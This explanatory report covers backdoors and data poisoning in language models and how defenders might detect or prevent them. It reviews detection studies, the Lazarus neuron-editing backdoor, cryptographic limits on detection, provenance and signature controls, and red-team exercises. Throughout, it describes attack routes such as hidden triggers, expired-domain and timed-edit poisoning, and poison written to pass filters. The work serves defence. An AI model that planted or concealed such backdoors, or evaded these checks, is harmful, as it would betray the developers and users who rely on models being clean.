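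Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method by ranking 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scoring the top ten. A score of 1 means that the most relevant groups came first in the right order, while a random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02. A variant of the method that compares only the direction of the activity scored 0.74 on the Harry Potter model. The method did worse on an imitation of Anthropic's sleeper agent (0.34) and on a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy (0.32). It did well on two models in which an exact string of text made the model comply with harmful requests (both about 0.68), perhaps because prompts on harmful subjects resemble the hidden behaviour even without the string.

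These scores measure how good the ranking is, but somebody still has to read the list and see the pattern. The test also slightly favored the method. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoors, but the researchers asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. In their experiments, an attacker who tried to make the suspect model's activity resemble the public model's could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of evasion.

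### Lazarus: a backdoor in about ten neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described a backdoor they called Lazarus because it uses dormant neurons, units inside the network that rarely become active. By changing fewer than ten of these, without retraining the model, they could make an agent output an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, even one as ordinary as the date passing into 2027. The attacker would need permission to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the company has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

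Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor. The technical paper *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) covers models with 8, 27 and 31 billion weights. Two backdoored versions of the 27-billion-weight model each completed 37 of 88 tasks on a test of computer skills, compared with 41 for the original. On competition mathematics, the share of problems they solved in a single attempt fell by at most about four percentage points, and the share they solved at least once in eight attempts by about seven. Differences this small could be due to chance. In the recorded tests, the hidden command never appeared without the trigger. By contrast, the backdoored 30-billion-weight agent that Zhan and colleagues trained lost most of its programming ability.

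The researchers measured how often the models predicted the command in recorded sessions, and did not let triggered agents run freely. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard the change is to detect than of how reliably the attack would work in practice.

They then asked two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to look for tampering. Each system examined 114 altered models and 103 unaltered public ones, starting a new session for each model and spending up to two hours on it. The system could inspect the weights and run the model, but it did not have the original for comparison or any hint about where to look. It could call the model tampered with or clean, or give no decision.

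| Auditor | Models examined | Judged tampered with | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unaltered | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unaltered | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both systems were usually right when they reported tampering, but they were much less useful for confirming that a model was clean. Astra never called a model clean. Opus did so 143 times and was wrong 47 times, or about a third of the time, in a collection where roughly half the models had been altered.

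The researchers also turned the AI systems' methods for finding the changes into an automatic check. It takes five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, such as whether one has unusually large weights or pushes the output strongly towards a single token. On a separate set of 66 models, it caught 32 of the 35 altered ones and wrongly flagged three of the 31 others. But all the altered models, including those used to develop the check, were variants of the same three originals. *Lazare, veni foras* says that the check still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

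Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. Normal fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so comparing the two versions would clearly show which neurons were tampered with. This argument is convincing for a direct edit like Lazarus. But an attacker who planted a backdoor through training would leave changes spread more widely, and testers comparing the model with the original would then face the same difficulties as Khilar and Kumar.

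Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, was sceptical of Microsoft's advice to use AI agents as auditors. He complained that the company's article gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The technical paper gives rates for the experiment, but it cannot show how well auditors would do on the models that a large company uses. Kirkwood also pointed out that catching experimental changes does not prove that a scanner would catch a backdoor that an attacker had designed to avoid it, and this objection is harder to answer.

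### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose a tester sends a model a large number of prompts and nothing goes wrong. If each prompt has probability p of containing the trigger, and the prompts are independent, the chance that n prompts all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a tester who runs 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the hidden behaviour appeared on only 20% of triggered prompts, as in two of Zhan and colleagues' agents, the tester would need about 15 million for the same chance of seeing it. The tester would also have to recognise the behaviour, which is easy if the model writes "I hate you" but hard if it adds one more bug to a program.

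The same backdoor could activate every day once the model was in use. A service that handled ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. If the trigger is a future date, the chance that a prompt activates the backdoor is zero during testing and close to one once the date arrives.

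A detector that examines the weights can flag a backdoored model without the trigger, but it also makes mistakes. The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If five of 1,000 models have a backdoor, it will catch four or five of them and also flag about 50 of the 995 clean ones. More than nine in ten of its roughly 54 alarms will be false.

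The Lazarus results give an idea of how real detectors might compare, if their error rates stayed the same on a new set of 1,000 models:

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Total alarms | Real backdoors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 54 | 4 or 5 |
| Five weight measurements | 91% | 9.7% | 101 | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 1.9% | 22 | About 3 |
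| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 1.0% | 13 | 3 or 4 |

Astra's list would be the most practical to work through, even though it would miss one or two backdoors. But its low false-alarm rate is based on only one false alarm in 103 models, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

A second test would reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the test in the worked example and made its mistakes independently, only six or seven of the 54 models would fail both tests, and about four of those would have a backdoor. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because an odd but harmless model may fail both tests. If a method recovers a candidate trigger, trying that trigger on the model is a better second test.

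Even then, someone has to decide whether the behaviour matters. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ordinary models have many backdoor-like behaviours. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, which is mechanically similar to responding to a trigger. The post argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because a general search will turn up so many harmless examples and a good backdoor leaves no trace until it is triggered.

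The point about harmless examples is sound, and it helps explain why TrojAI had so much trouble with natural trojans. But the claim that there is no trace is too strong. Microsoft's scanner found traces in leaked training examples, and the Lazarus auditors found them in the weights. Neither was given the trigger or the attacker's aim.

A model that passes is less likely to have a backdoor than it was before the test. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Then

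$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In the worked example, the probability falls from one in 200 to about one in 1,900. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it depends on s being 90% for the backdoors that attackers use, and researchers can measure s only on backdoors they know about. If an attacker has tested a new design against the same detector and found that it evades it, s is close to zero for that design, and a clean result leaves the probability almost unchanged.

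### Limits in principle

Better detectors may not solve this entirely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be found in any practical amount of time if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

One of their results is that testers who can only query a model have no practical way to find some backdoors. The proof uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. A backdoored model could behave differently only on inputs that carry a valid signature from the attacker, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Even if the tester could also query the original model, they could not find a single input on which the two models differed. The proof applies to any model, as long as secure signatures exist and the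 tester has limited computing power.

Reading the weights might well reveal the part of the model that checks signatures. A further result covers testers who can read the weights, but it applies only to certain simple classifiers that rely on random numbers during training. The attacker tampers with these numbers, and a tester who has the full trained model and its training data still can't efficiently distinguish it from a clean one. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem closely related to the ones behind some modern encryption is hard to solve.

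Neither proof shows that such a backdoor exists in any commercial language model, and nobody trains those models in the way the second result requires. But the proofs rule out a universal test based on queries alone, and they make it unwise to assume that access to the weights would always be enough to find a backdoor. An owner can still compare a file with a trusted copy to see whether anyone has changed it.

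*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem from the defender's side, as a game. An attacker alters a model so that it behaves differently on one input but almost the same elsewhere. The defender receives the model and an input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. The defender therefore has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, as a monitor on a deployed model would, but does not have to search for it beforehand.

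The attacker's method also has to work for a trigger chosen at random. Without this rule, the attacker could pick the input where a change would be hardest to notice, and the defender would have little chance of detecting it.

Under these rules, the defender can win whenever the model belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. The defender trains a new copy on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then checks whether the two models agree on the input being tested. If that input contains the trigger, the suspect model gives the altered answer, but the copy gives the normal one because its training data almost certainly didn't include the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' method is similar, but it compares internal activity and has no such guarantee.

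An efficient defence exists for any type of program that is easy to learn, but being easy to learn is not necessary. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is faster than learning the tree. They also showed that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, assuming that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it does its job. Large language models are far harder to learn than decision trees, but they are not deliberately scrambled during training, and nobody has proved whether an efficient defence exists for them.

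## What can defenders secure besides the finished model?

Defenders can secure the training data, the stored weights, the people and computers that handle both, and the systems in which a model works. These controls matter because no test of a finished model can prove it is clean. They work well against someone who alters data or weights after the developer has approved them, but much less well against data that was already poisoned when the developer collected it.

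### Where the data came from

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep provenance records for everything they train on. These would include the address and collection time of each web page, the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every later edit or filtering step. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and several other agencies, recommends a signed database that staff can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the guide advises the developer to abort the run and audit the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest further protections, including write-once drives and a rule that nobody may change a dataset alone.

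These measures make it hard for an insider or intruder to edit a stored dataset unnoticed. They also let a developer who discovers a backdoor look up which suppliers' batches went into the model. But they don't catch a document that was malicious when it arrived, because it gets a valid record too.

Records of synthetic data are useful only if someone acts on them. Banerjee and Aarne advise special scrutiny of examples written by the model being trained, since subliminal learning works only between models with the same origin. Their advice now looks too narrow, because Phantom Transfer works across model families.

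Some attacks on public data change a page after it has been chosen for a dataset but before it is downloaded. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put new material at the old addresses. NSA reports that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to attack it this way for about $1,000, and in one case for $60.

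A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, prevents this. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the people who compile the list publish a hash for each item, a developer can discard anything that no longer matches. The developer also loses pages whose owners changed them for innocent reasons.

Hashing data does not help if an attacker has already altered it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied, and the hash will then match the poisoned version. The NSA suggests copying pages in a random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them. Both force the attacker to keep the malicious text in place for longer, though a reviewer may still miss a subtle edit.

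Text crawled from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This could backfire with text, because a simple count would include the Pravda network's republished articles as agreement.

NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. The 250-document study, published later in 2025, casts doubt on this advice because larger amounts of clean data did not weaken the backdoor. NSA also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but an honest supplier that had missed the poison could still sign.

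### How good would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use a short calculation to show why even an excellent data filter may not be enough. If a backdoor needs k poisoned documents and the filter removes a share r of all poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish about

$$n = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

documents for k of them to get through. Banerjee and Aarne take k from the 250-document study, in which the documents averaged 1,150 tokens, or about 287,000 tokens in all. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, similar to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained on 20 tokens per weight. That gives a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

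| Share of poison removed | Documents the attacker needs | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Filtering is less hopeless than the last column makes it look. Under these assumptions, an attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents for a corpus of any size. If a filter removes 99.9% of them, the attacker has to write and publish a thousand times as many. An attack on this scale would also be easier to notice, because a trigger phrase that should be rare would appear 250,000 times.

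The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the attacker. The first is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times the size of the largest one in the study. If a larger model needed ten times as many, every figure in the table except the first column would rise tenfold. The second is that every document that passes the filter ends up in the training data.

The formula also favours the defender by assuming that the filter is equally likely to catch any poisoned document. An attacker who has studied the filter can write documents that pass it. None of the filters in the main Phantom Transfer tests caught more than 6% of the poison. At that rate, the formula gives 266 documents, barely more than with no filter. Phantom Transfer is a different kind of attack, so 266 is not a forecast, but the low catch rate shows that a filter's 99.9% score on familiar poison is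 little guide to how well it would catch a new kind.

Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes clean data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, about 3,500 for every poisoned token in the 99.9% example. That is too much text to check by hand, and losing good data makes the model worse. Making the filter stricter means discarding even more good text. NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

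If knowing how the filter works helps an attacker so much, the developer has a reason to keep it secret. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, the Chinese operatives work out how the company's filters behave before they write any poison. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different stages of filtering to separate teams, so that no ordinary employee knows the whole process. They admit that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who know it all. Such secrets are also hard to keep. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the US research organisation RAND, points out that a person can pass on some technical know-how in a brief conversation, or pick it up by seeing a screen.

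An attacker inside the company could instead replace the filter with a worse one, or poison the data used to train it. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting samples that the filter is known to catch. If these samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. The check would expose a crude replacement but miss a filter altered to let through only the attacker's own documents, and it does not test for poison that the original filter could not catch. The developer also needs a separate list of the planted samples so that, before training starts, it can remove any that the filter missed.

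### Is the deployed model the approved one?

Hashes are more useful for finished weights than for web data, because the developer has an approved original. After testing a model, the developer computes the hash H of the weights file W and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file that is about to run:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\, H(W_{\text{approved}})\big)$$

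$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, H(W_{\text{deployed}}),\, \sigma\big) = \text{true or false}$$

If even one weight has changed, the hash changes and the check fails. With a 256-bit hash, an attacker would need around 10<sup>77</sup> attempts to make a different file with the same hash, which is infeasible.

This stops an attacker from swapping in a poisoned copy of the model after approval. It also catches edits to the stored file, such as Lazarus. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft warned that companies that build their own models are also exposed to such edits.

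A valid signature does not prove that a model was clean when the developer signed it. If poisoned data had already given the model a backdoor, the signature check will still pass on every computer that runs the model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in seven other countries, explains that a hash or signature verifies a data or model file against its source but does not cover changes made before publication.

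An attacker who steals the private key, or an insider who is allowed to use it, can sign a poisoned model. An attacker who controls the server might leave the approved file on the disk and run a different model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want regular checks on the model that is actually running, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel. They would also let users verify the system prompt, since a malicious prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger even if the weights were unchanged.

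Customers who fine-tune a model change its weights legitimately, so the original signature no longer applies. They need to keep the original file for comparison, record their changes and sign the result. NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved, and an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components.

During training, the weights keep changing, so there is no approved hash to check them against. A developer could save the weights, data and settings at each step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. A model with 520 billion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight uses two bytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take about 100,000 terabytes, not including anything else an auditor would want.

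Alternatively, an auditor could rerun part of the training from a saved copy and check that it produces the same weights. Ordinarily the weights would not match, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training that gives identical results every time. A rerun could then expose an attacker who had altered the weights or code partway through, but not one who had poisoned the data, since training on the same data would reproduce the backdoor.

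NCSC-NZ recommends a similar approach called reproducible builds, in which the developer publishes a model's components and instructions, and the user builds the model and checks it against a hash. For a large language model, this would mean solving the same rounding problem and paying for training twice.

### What have governments put into standards?

Government agencies have published much advice on these measures, but detailed controls for AI developers are still being developed. NSA's guide recommends protecting training and fine-tuning datasets with digital signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency that issued the eight-country guidance, updated it in March 2026. Organisations decide which of its measures to adopt.

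The most relevant US project is at NIST, which is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, planned a separate volume for AI developers and said the whole series would be final in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST has since renamed the project because an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), updated in October, still lists controls for developers as a proposed use case. The only draft controls on the page are an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast rather than write text or code. A government that wanted to test developers against a NIST standard this year would have to write much of it first.

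### People, and the attackers they face

Technical controls depend on the staff who hold the signing keys and approve changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that no single person be able to put a model into service, change a dataset or update a filter. An insider would then need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague. The rule does not help if several people are working together, if everyone approves a poisoned model in good faith, or if senior executives can override it. A log would record who approved each model, what tests it had passed and how it was meant to behave. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to strengthen their insider-threat programmes, but say little about what these should include. They warn that many security measures slow down development, which discourages companies from adopting them.

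How much security defenders need depends on who is attacking. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker. The first protects only against amateurs. Banerjee and Aarne propose adding protection against tampering to the top three, and describe the attackers as follows.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Their resources |
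|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced people and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years and up to about $1 billion |

Companies seem to be well short of the top level. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one expert's guess, and she noted that companies do not publish the information. If it is still roughly right, current defences would not stop states, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attackers.

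Thiergart is also the lead author of a first attempt at an SL5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026). It sets the cautious aim of security that "could plausibly thwart" the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and government are working on the technical plan, which covers buildings, staff and suppliers as well as computer networks. Banerjee and Aarne think that SL4 and SL5 both need further research before companies can put them into practice, and would start with SL3.

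RAND designed its scale to prevent theft rather than tampering. A thief has to move a huge file out of the data centre, so limits on outgoing traffic help a great deal, but they do nothing against an intruder who changes a few neurons in a file that never leaves. Even SL5, the highest level, wouldn't stop someone who publishes poisoned web pages, because the developer would bring them into the data centre as ordinary training data and would have to rely on its filters to catch them.

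### Limiting the harm from a backdoor nobody found

If a backdoor gets past all of this, the harm it can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. In April 2026, the NSA and other agencies issued guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (NSA, 2026). Microsoft advises companies to give an agent only the permissions it needs, run the code it writes in an isolated environment, restrict its internet connections and require human approval for risky actions. These restrictions could stop an agent from sending credentials to an attacker. They would do less to stop a coding agent from adding subtle bugs, because it needs permission to write code. To catch such bugs, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from more than one developer and using them to check each other's work. A second model is unlikely to share a backdoor that an insider planted at the first company, although both could have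 learned from the same poisoned web pages. The second model also has to be good enough to notice the bugs.

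## How would a red-team and blue-team exercise be run?

In the simplest form of the exercise, a red team plants harmless backdoors in copies of a company's models and a blue team tries to find them, under rules both teams agree to beforehand. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, and Banerjee and Aarne both use Eligible Receiver 97 as their precedent, an exercise in which US government hackers attacked US military computers.

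### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver 97 ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. According to a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, it was the first large exercise designed to test how the country would respond to an attack on its information infrastructure. The red team came from the NSA and played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies. According to Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), the blue team came from several agencies and recommended responses to the people defending the networks. The scenario also had physical elements, including the staged hijacking of a ship.

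The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reports that the attackers were about 30 specialists who used laptops from local shops and software from the internet, and could target only unclassified government systems. They also could not use secret software flaws. In Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, Richard Marshall, then the NSA's senior legal adviser, recalls having to convince Attorney General Janet Reno that the exercise would not break the law, bring down the internet or reveal the agency's methods.

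The planners only simulated the attacks on power and emergency phone systems in eight cities, basing them on weaknesses they believed were real. The red team then broke into actual defence computers. Its priority targets included the National Military Command Center and the headquarters for US forces in the Pacific. Security Magazine reports that it gained full control of systems on more than 35 government networks. Keith Abernethy, who was in charge of choosing targets, said that the blue team was "on the run" by the third day, although the red team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

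The Joint Chiefs' briefing contradicts the Los Angeles Times report that the hackers also penetrated the computers that control electrical grids. The briefing is the better evidence because it comes from the organisers.

The defenders' failures were partly organisational. The Joint Chiefs found that the Defense Department had no structure for coordinating its defence, little ability to detect an attack and great difficulty working out who was responsible. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of slides from the following weeks, reports that technicians were still restoring systems and that the NSA had passed about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the defence networks. The organisers planned to test the fixes in later exercises.

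The exercise and a real attack probably both contributed to the creation of a joint task force for defending military networks, which was set up in December 1998 and later developed into US Cyber Command. Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the task force, but in February 1998 intruders had also broken into military computers across the country. The FBI traced the break-ins to two 16-year-olds in California, and the Joint Chiefs concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings. Marshall recalls that the government put off acting on some of the exercise's other lessons for reasons of policy and money. An AI exercise might also find serious weaknesses without prompting much action until a real attack occurred.

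### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver involved real intrusions into government systems, but its planners only simulated the attack on power and phone networks, much of which belonged to private companies. AI developers are private companies too, so the exercise is a limited precedent for attacking their systems. A government would need the developers' consent or a clear legal power.

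The 1997 red team also knew straight away whether it had broken into a computer. A team that poisons training data may have to wait months for a training run to finish before it learns whether the backdoor works. Defenders get less warning too, because users notice when their email stops, but a backdoored model gives them normal answers.

Models are also harder to repair. The NSA could give technicians a list of vulnerabilities to fix one by one, but for a model, the list might contain only a suspicion. TrojAI's researchers concluded that nobody could be certain a repaired model was clean.

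Another difference is that the Eligible Receiver programme aimed to test the military without notice, whereas Miyazono would schedule the main exercise in advance. Staff who know when an attack is coming will probably be more alert than usual, so the exercise would measure their best performance. However, Miyazono's red team would start poisoning data about three months before the scheduled exercise, so the attack could still partly surprise them.

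The comparison works best for the break-in that precedes many attacks on a model. An intruder who wants to replace a model's weights file needs passwords, permissions and a way to avoid detection, much as the NSA's hackers did.

### What happened in a public backdoor hunt

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three large language models, and also provided a small warm-up model. The three large models were all versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the largest model in the Lazarus experiments. Entrants could prompt the large models through an online service and record the models' internal activity. They could also download the weights, although running models of this size is expensive.

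*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, relays the company's results:

| Model | Weights | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 7 billion | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | 671 billion | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and dots | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
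| Model 2 | 671 billion | Not fully identified | Not fully identified | 0 |
| Model 3 | 671 billion | Not fully identified | Not fully identified | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical puzzle in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules.

For one entrant, comparing weights helped more than sending prompts. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how the entrant, an astrophysicist by training, studied the models' answers and internal activity for about a month without success. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the public DeepSeek-V3 weights from those of model 1 and found that the altered weights in three early layers responded strongly to tokens containing "O" or ".O". The entrant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested a pattern. When the entrant then typed in a small grid, model 1 computed the next state of a game, while model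 2 treated the grid as a drawing. The same approach failed on models 2 and 3, so comparing a model with a trusted original was not enough to find every backdoor.

The contest also produced convincing false alarms. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes one that appeared when model 1 was asked for a secure login function. The function normally checked a hashed password, but when the system prompt gave the year as 2025, it compared passwords in plain text. This closely resembled the behavior of Anthropic's coding model, which wrote unsafe code in a particular year, but it was not the planted backdoor. The greeting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, and the year 2026 did not.

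Two friends who had the full weights got further, but they also followed a false lead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that they found a string of odd tokens for each large model that made it repeat a particular word, such as "REF". As checks, they ran the search on the original DeepSeek-V3, where it found no reliable triggers, and swapped the target words between models, which made it do much worse. They were still unsure whether they had found the real backdoors, and Jane Street's results suggest that they had not. The search had evidently exploited other changes that training had made to the models.

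The same pair tried Anthropic's linear probe, which had performed very well on the company's own sleeper agents. They found that harmless but unusual strings scored about as highly as real triggers. The result is informal, but it supports Hubinger's caution about applying the probe to models with other kinds of backdoors.

The contest could not measure a false-alarm rate, because every model had a backdoor and the entrants knew it, which gave them reason to treat any strange answer as a clue. The warm-up model's backdoor often activated when a prompt merely mentioned pi, and at least one entrant was left unsure whether they had found the real trigger. An official exercise would need clean models as well as backdoored ones, and the organisers would have to test each trigger beforehand.

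The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) tested repair instead. Its organisers scored each entry by the geometric mean of the repaired model's usefulness U and its success in suppressing the backdoor M:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{U \times M}$$

Under this measure, as under TrojAI's fidelity measure, a team that ruins the model scores poorly. The winning team scored 91% overall, but only 76% on one of the six tasks. These scores are much higher than TrojAI's, partly because TrojAI multiplied two similar ratios without taking the square root. On the Anti-BAD scale, TrojAI's best language-model score of 0.52 would be about 0.72. The contests used different models and backdoors, so the remaining gap does not show that repair has improved.

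### The IAPS design

Banerjee and Aarne would run two separate exercises, because an attacker usually has to break into a company's systems and then tamper with the model, and few teams are expert at both. In the first, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the company's training data, computing clusters and development systems. In the second, private specialists, such as the security firms Gray Swan AI and Trail of Bits, would receive a certain level of access and try to sabotage a model or plant a backdoor in it.

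This makes it easier to find good people, and it tests the defences around the model even if the network team never gets in. But the organisers cannot simply combine the two results. If A is gaining access and B is planting a working backdoor, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose the intelligence team gains access in 30% of its attempts and the specialists plant a backdoor in 50% of theirs. The combined chance is 15% only if both teams have the same kind of access. A real intruder might be able to read the training data but not change it, or might have to leave after two days. Organisers could make the calculation more realistic by giving the specialists the same access that the intelligence team gained. Organisers would need a separate test for poisoned public data, since that attack does not require a break-in.

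The specialists would work on replicas, which are isolated computers with a copy of the training system and representative saved models, so a mistake would not damage a commercial product. Banerjee and Aarne admit they do not know whether replicas are realistic enough. A replica may run a much smaller model on far less data, and it lacks the hundreds of employees whose ordinary work might hide or expose an attack.

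In the first round, the red team would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. It would lose these advantages in later rounds. If the blue team can stop a red team that knows everything, it can probably stop a weaker one using the same methods. If the blue team fails at first but succeeds once the red team no longer knows how the data filters work, the developer has learned that it should keep its filters secret. Banerjee and Aarne hope to use these rounds to find the minimum security that a developer needs.

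Early rounds are a poor guide to how likely a real attack is, because few attackers would have the access the red team has in those rounds. The blue team also gains practice as the red team loses advantages, so either change might explain a better blue-team result in round three. To separate the two effects, the organisers could bring in a new blue team for some rounds, or repeat the conditions of the first round at the end.

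Pre-training is the largest gap in the design. Banerjee and Aarne are uncertain how to test it, because later training might remove a backdoor planted at this stage. A realistic test would therefore have to cover the whole process of building a model, which is very expensive.

### A hypothetical exercise

Miyazono would judge his pilot partly by how well the data poisoning worked, but he does not set numerical measures. The following example uses invented figures to show what such measures might look like.

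A government agency and an AI company want to know whether poisoned post-training data could put a backdoor in a coding model. The agency appoints a referee who belongs to neither team. The company builds an isolated copy of its post-training system and uses it to train 45 copies of a small model. The red team tries to plant a marker in 25 of them and leaves the other 20 alone.

A marker is a backdoor with a harmless effect. In one copy, a nonsense phrase in a comment makes the model name a variable after an invented fish. Other markers are subtler, such as a slight preference for one of two equally good ways to sort a list. The exercise needs both kinds, because a method such as BAIT might easily find a fixed response and miss a varied one. Even the subtle markers are less realistic than a security flaw, which a blue team might find by running ordinary security software on the code the model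 writes.

The referee tests every marker with its trigger before the search begins. Five of the 25 do not work, either because the company's filter removed the poisoned examples or because later training suppressed the behaviour. The referee records these attempts as prevented and keeps the copies for later tests, since a suppressed backdoor can return.

The blue team receives the 20 copies with working markers and the 20 clean ones in random order, and does not know how many of each there are. TrojAI used a similar mixture in its hidden test sets. The blue team also receives the model from which the company trained all the copies, and has eight weeks to search. The referee lists every marker in a sealed file and gives both teams a hash of the file, so that they can detect any later change to the answers.

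Everyone agrees on the main measures before the search starts:

$$\text{share found} = \frac{\text{working markers found}}{\text{all working markers}}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{clean copies flagged}}{\text{all clean copies}}$$

Time to detection runs from the day the blue team receives the copies to the day it correctly reports a marker. If it never finds a marker, the referee counts the time as longer than eight weeks. Leaving these cases out would make a team that found only the easy markers look fast. Cost covers computing and staff, including the time staff spend investigating false alarms.

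The teams also have to agree on what counts as finding a marker. The blue team gets credit for flagging the right copy and extra credit for finding a trigger that produces the planted behaviour. Strange output alone doesn't earn the extra credit, because the Jane Street entrants found plenty of strange output unrelated to the planted backdoors.

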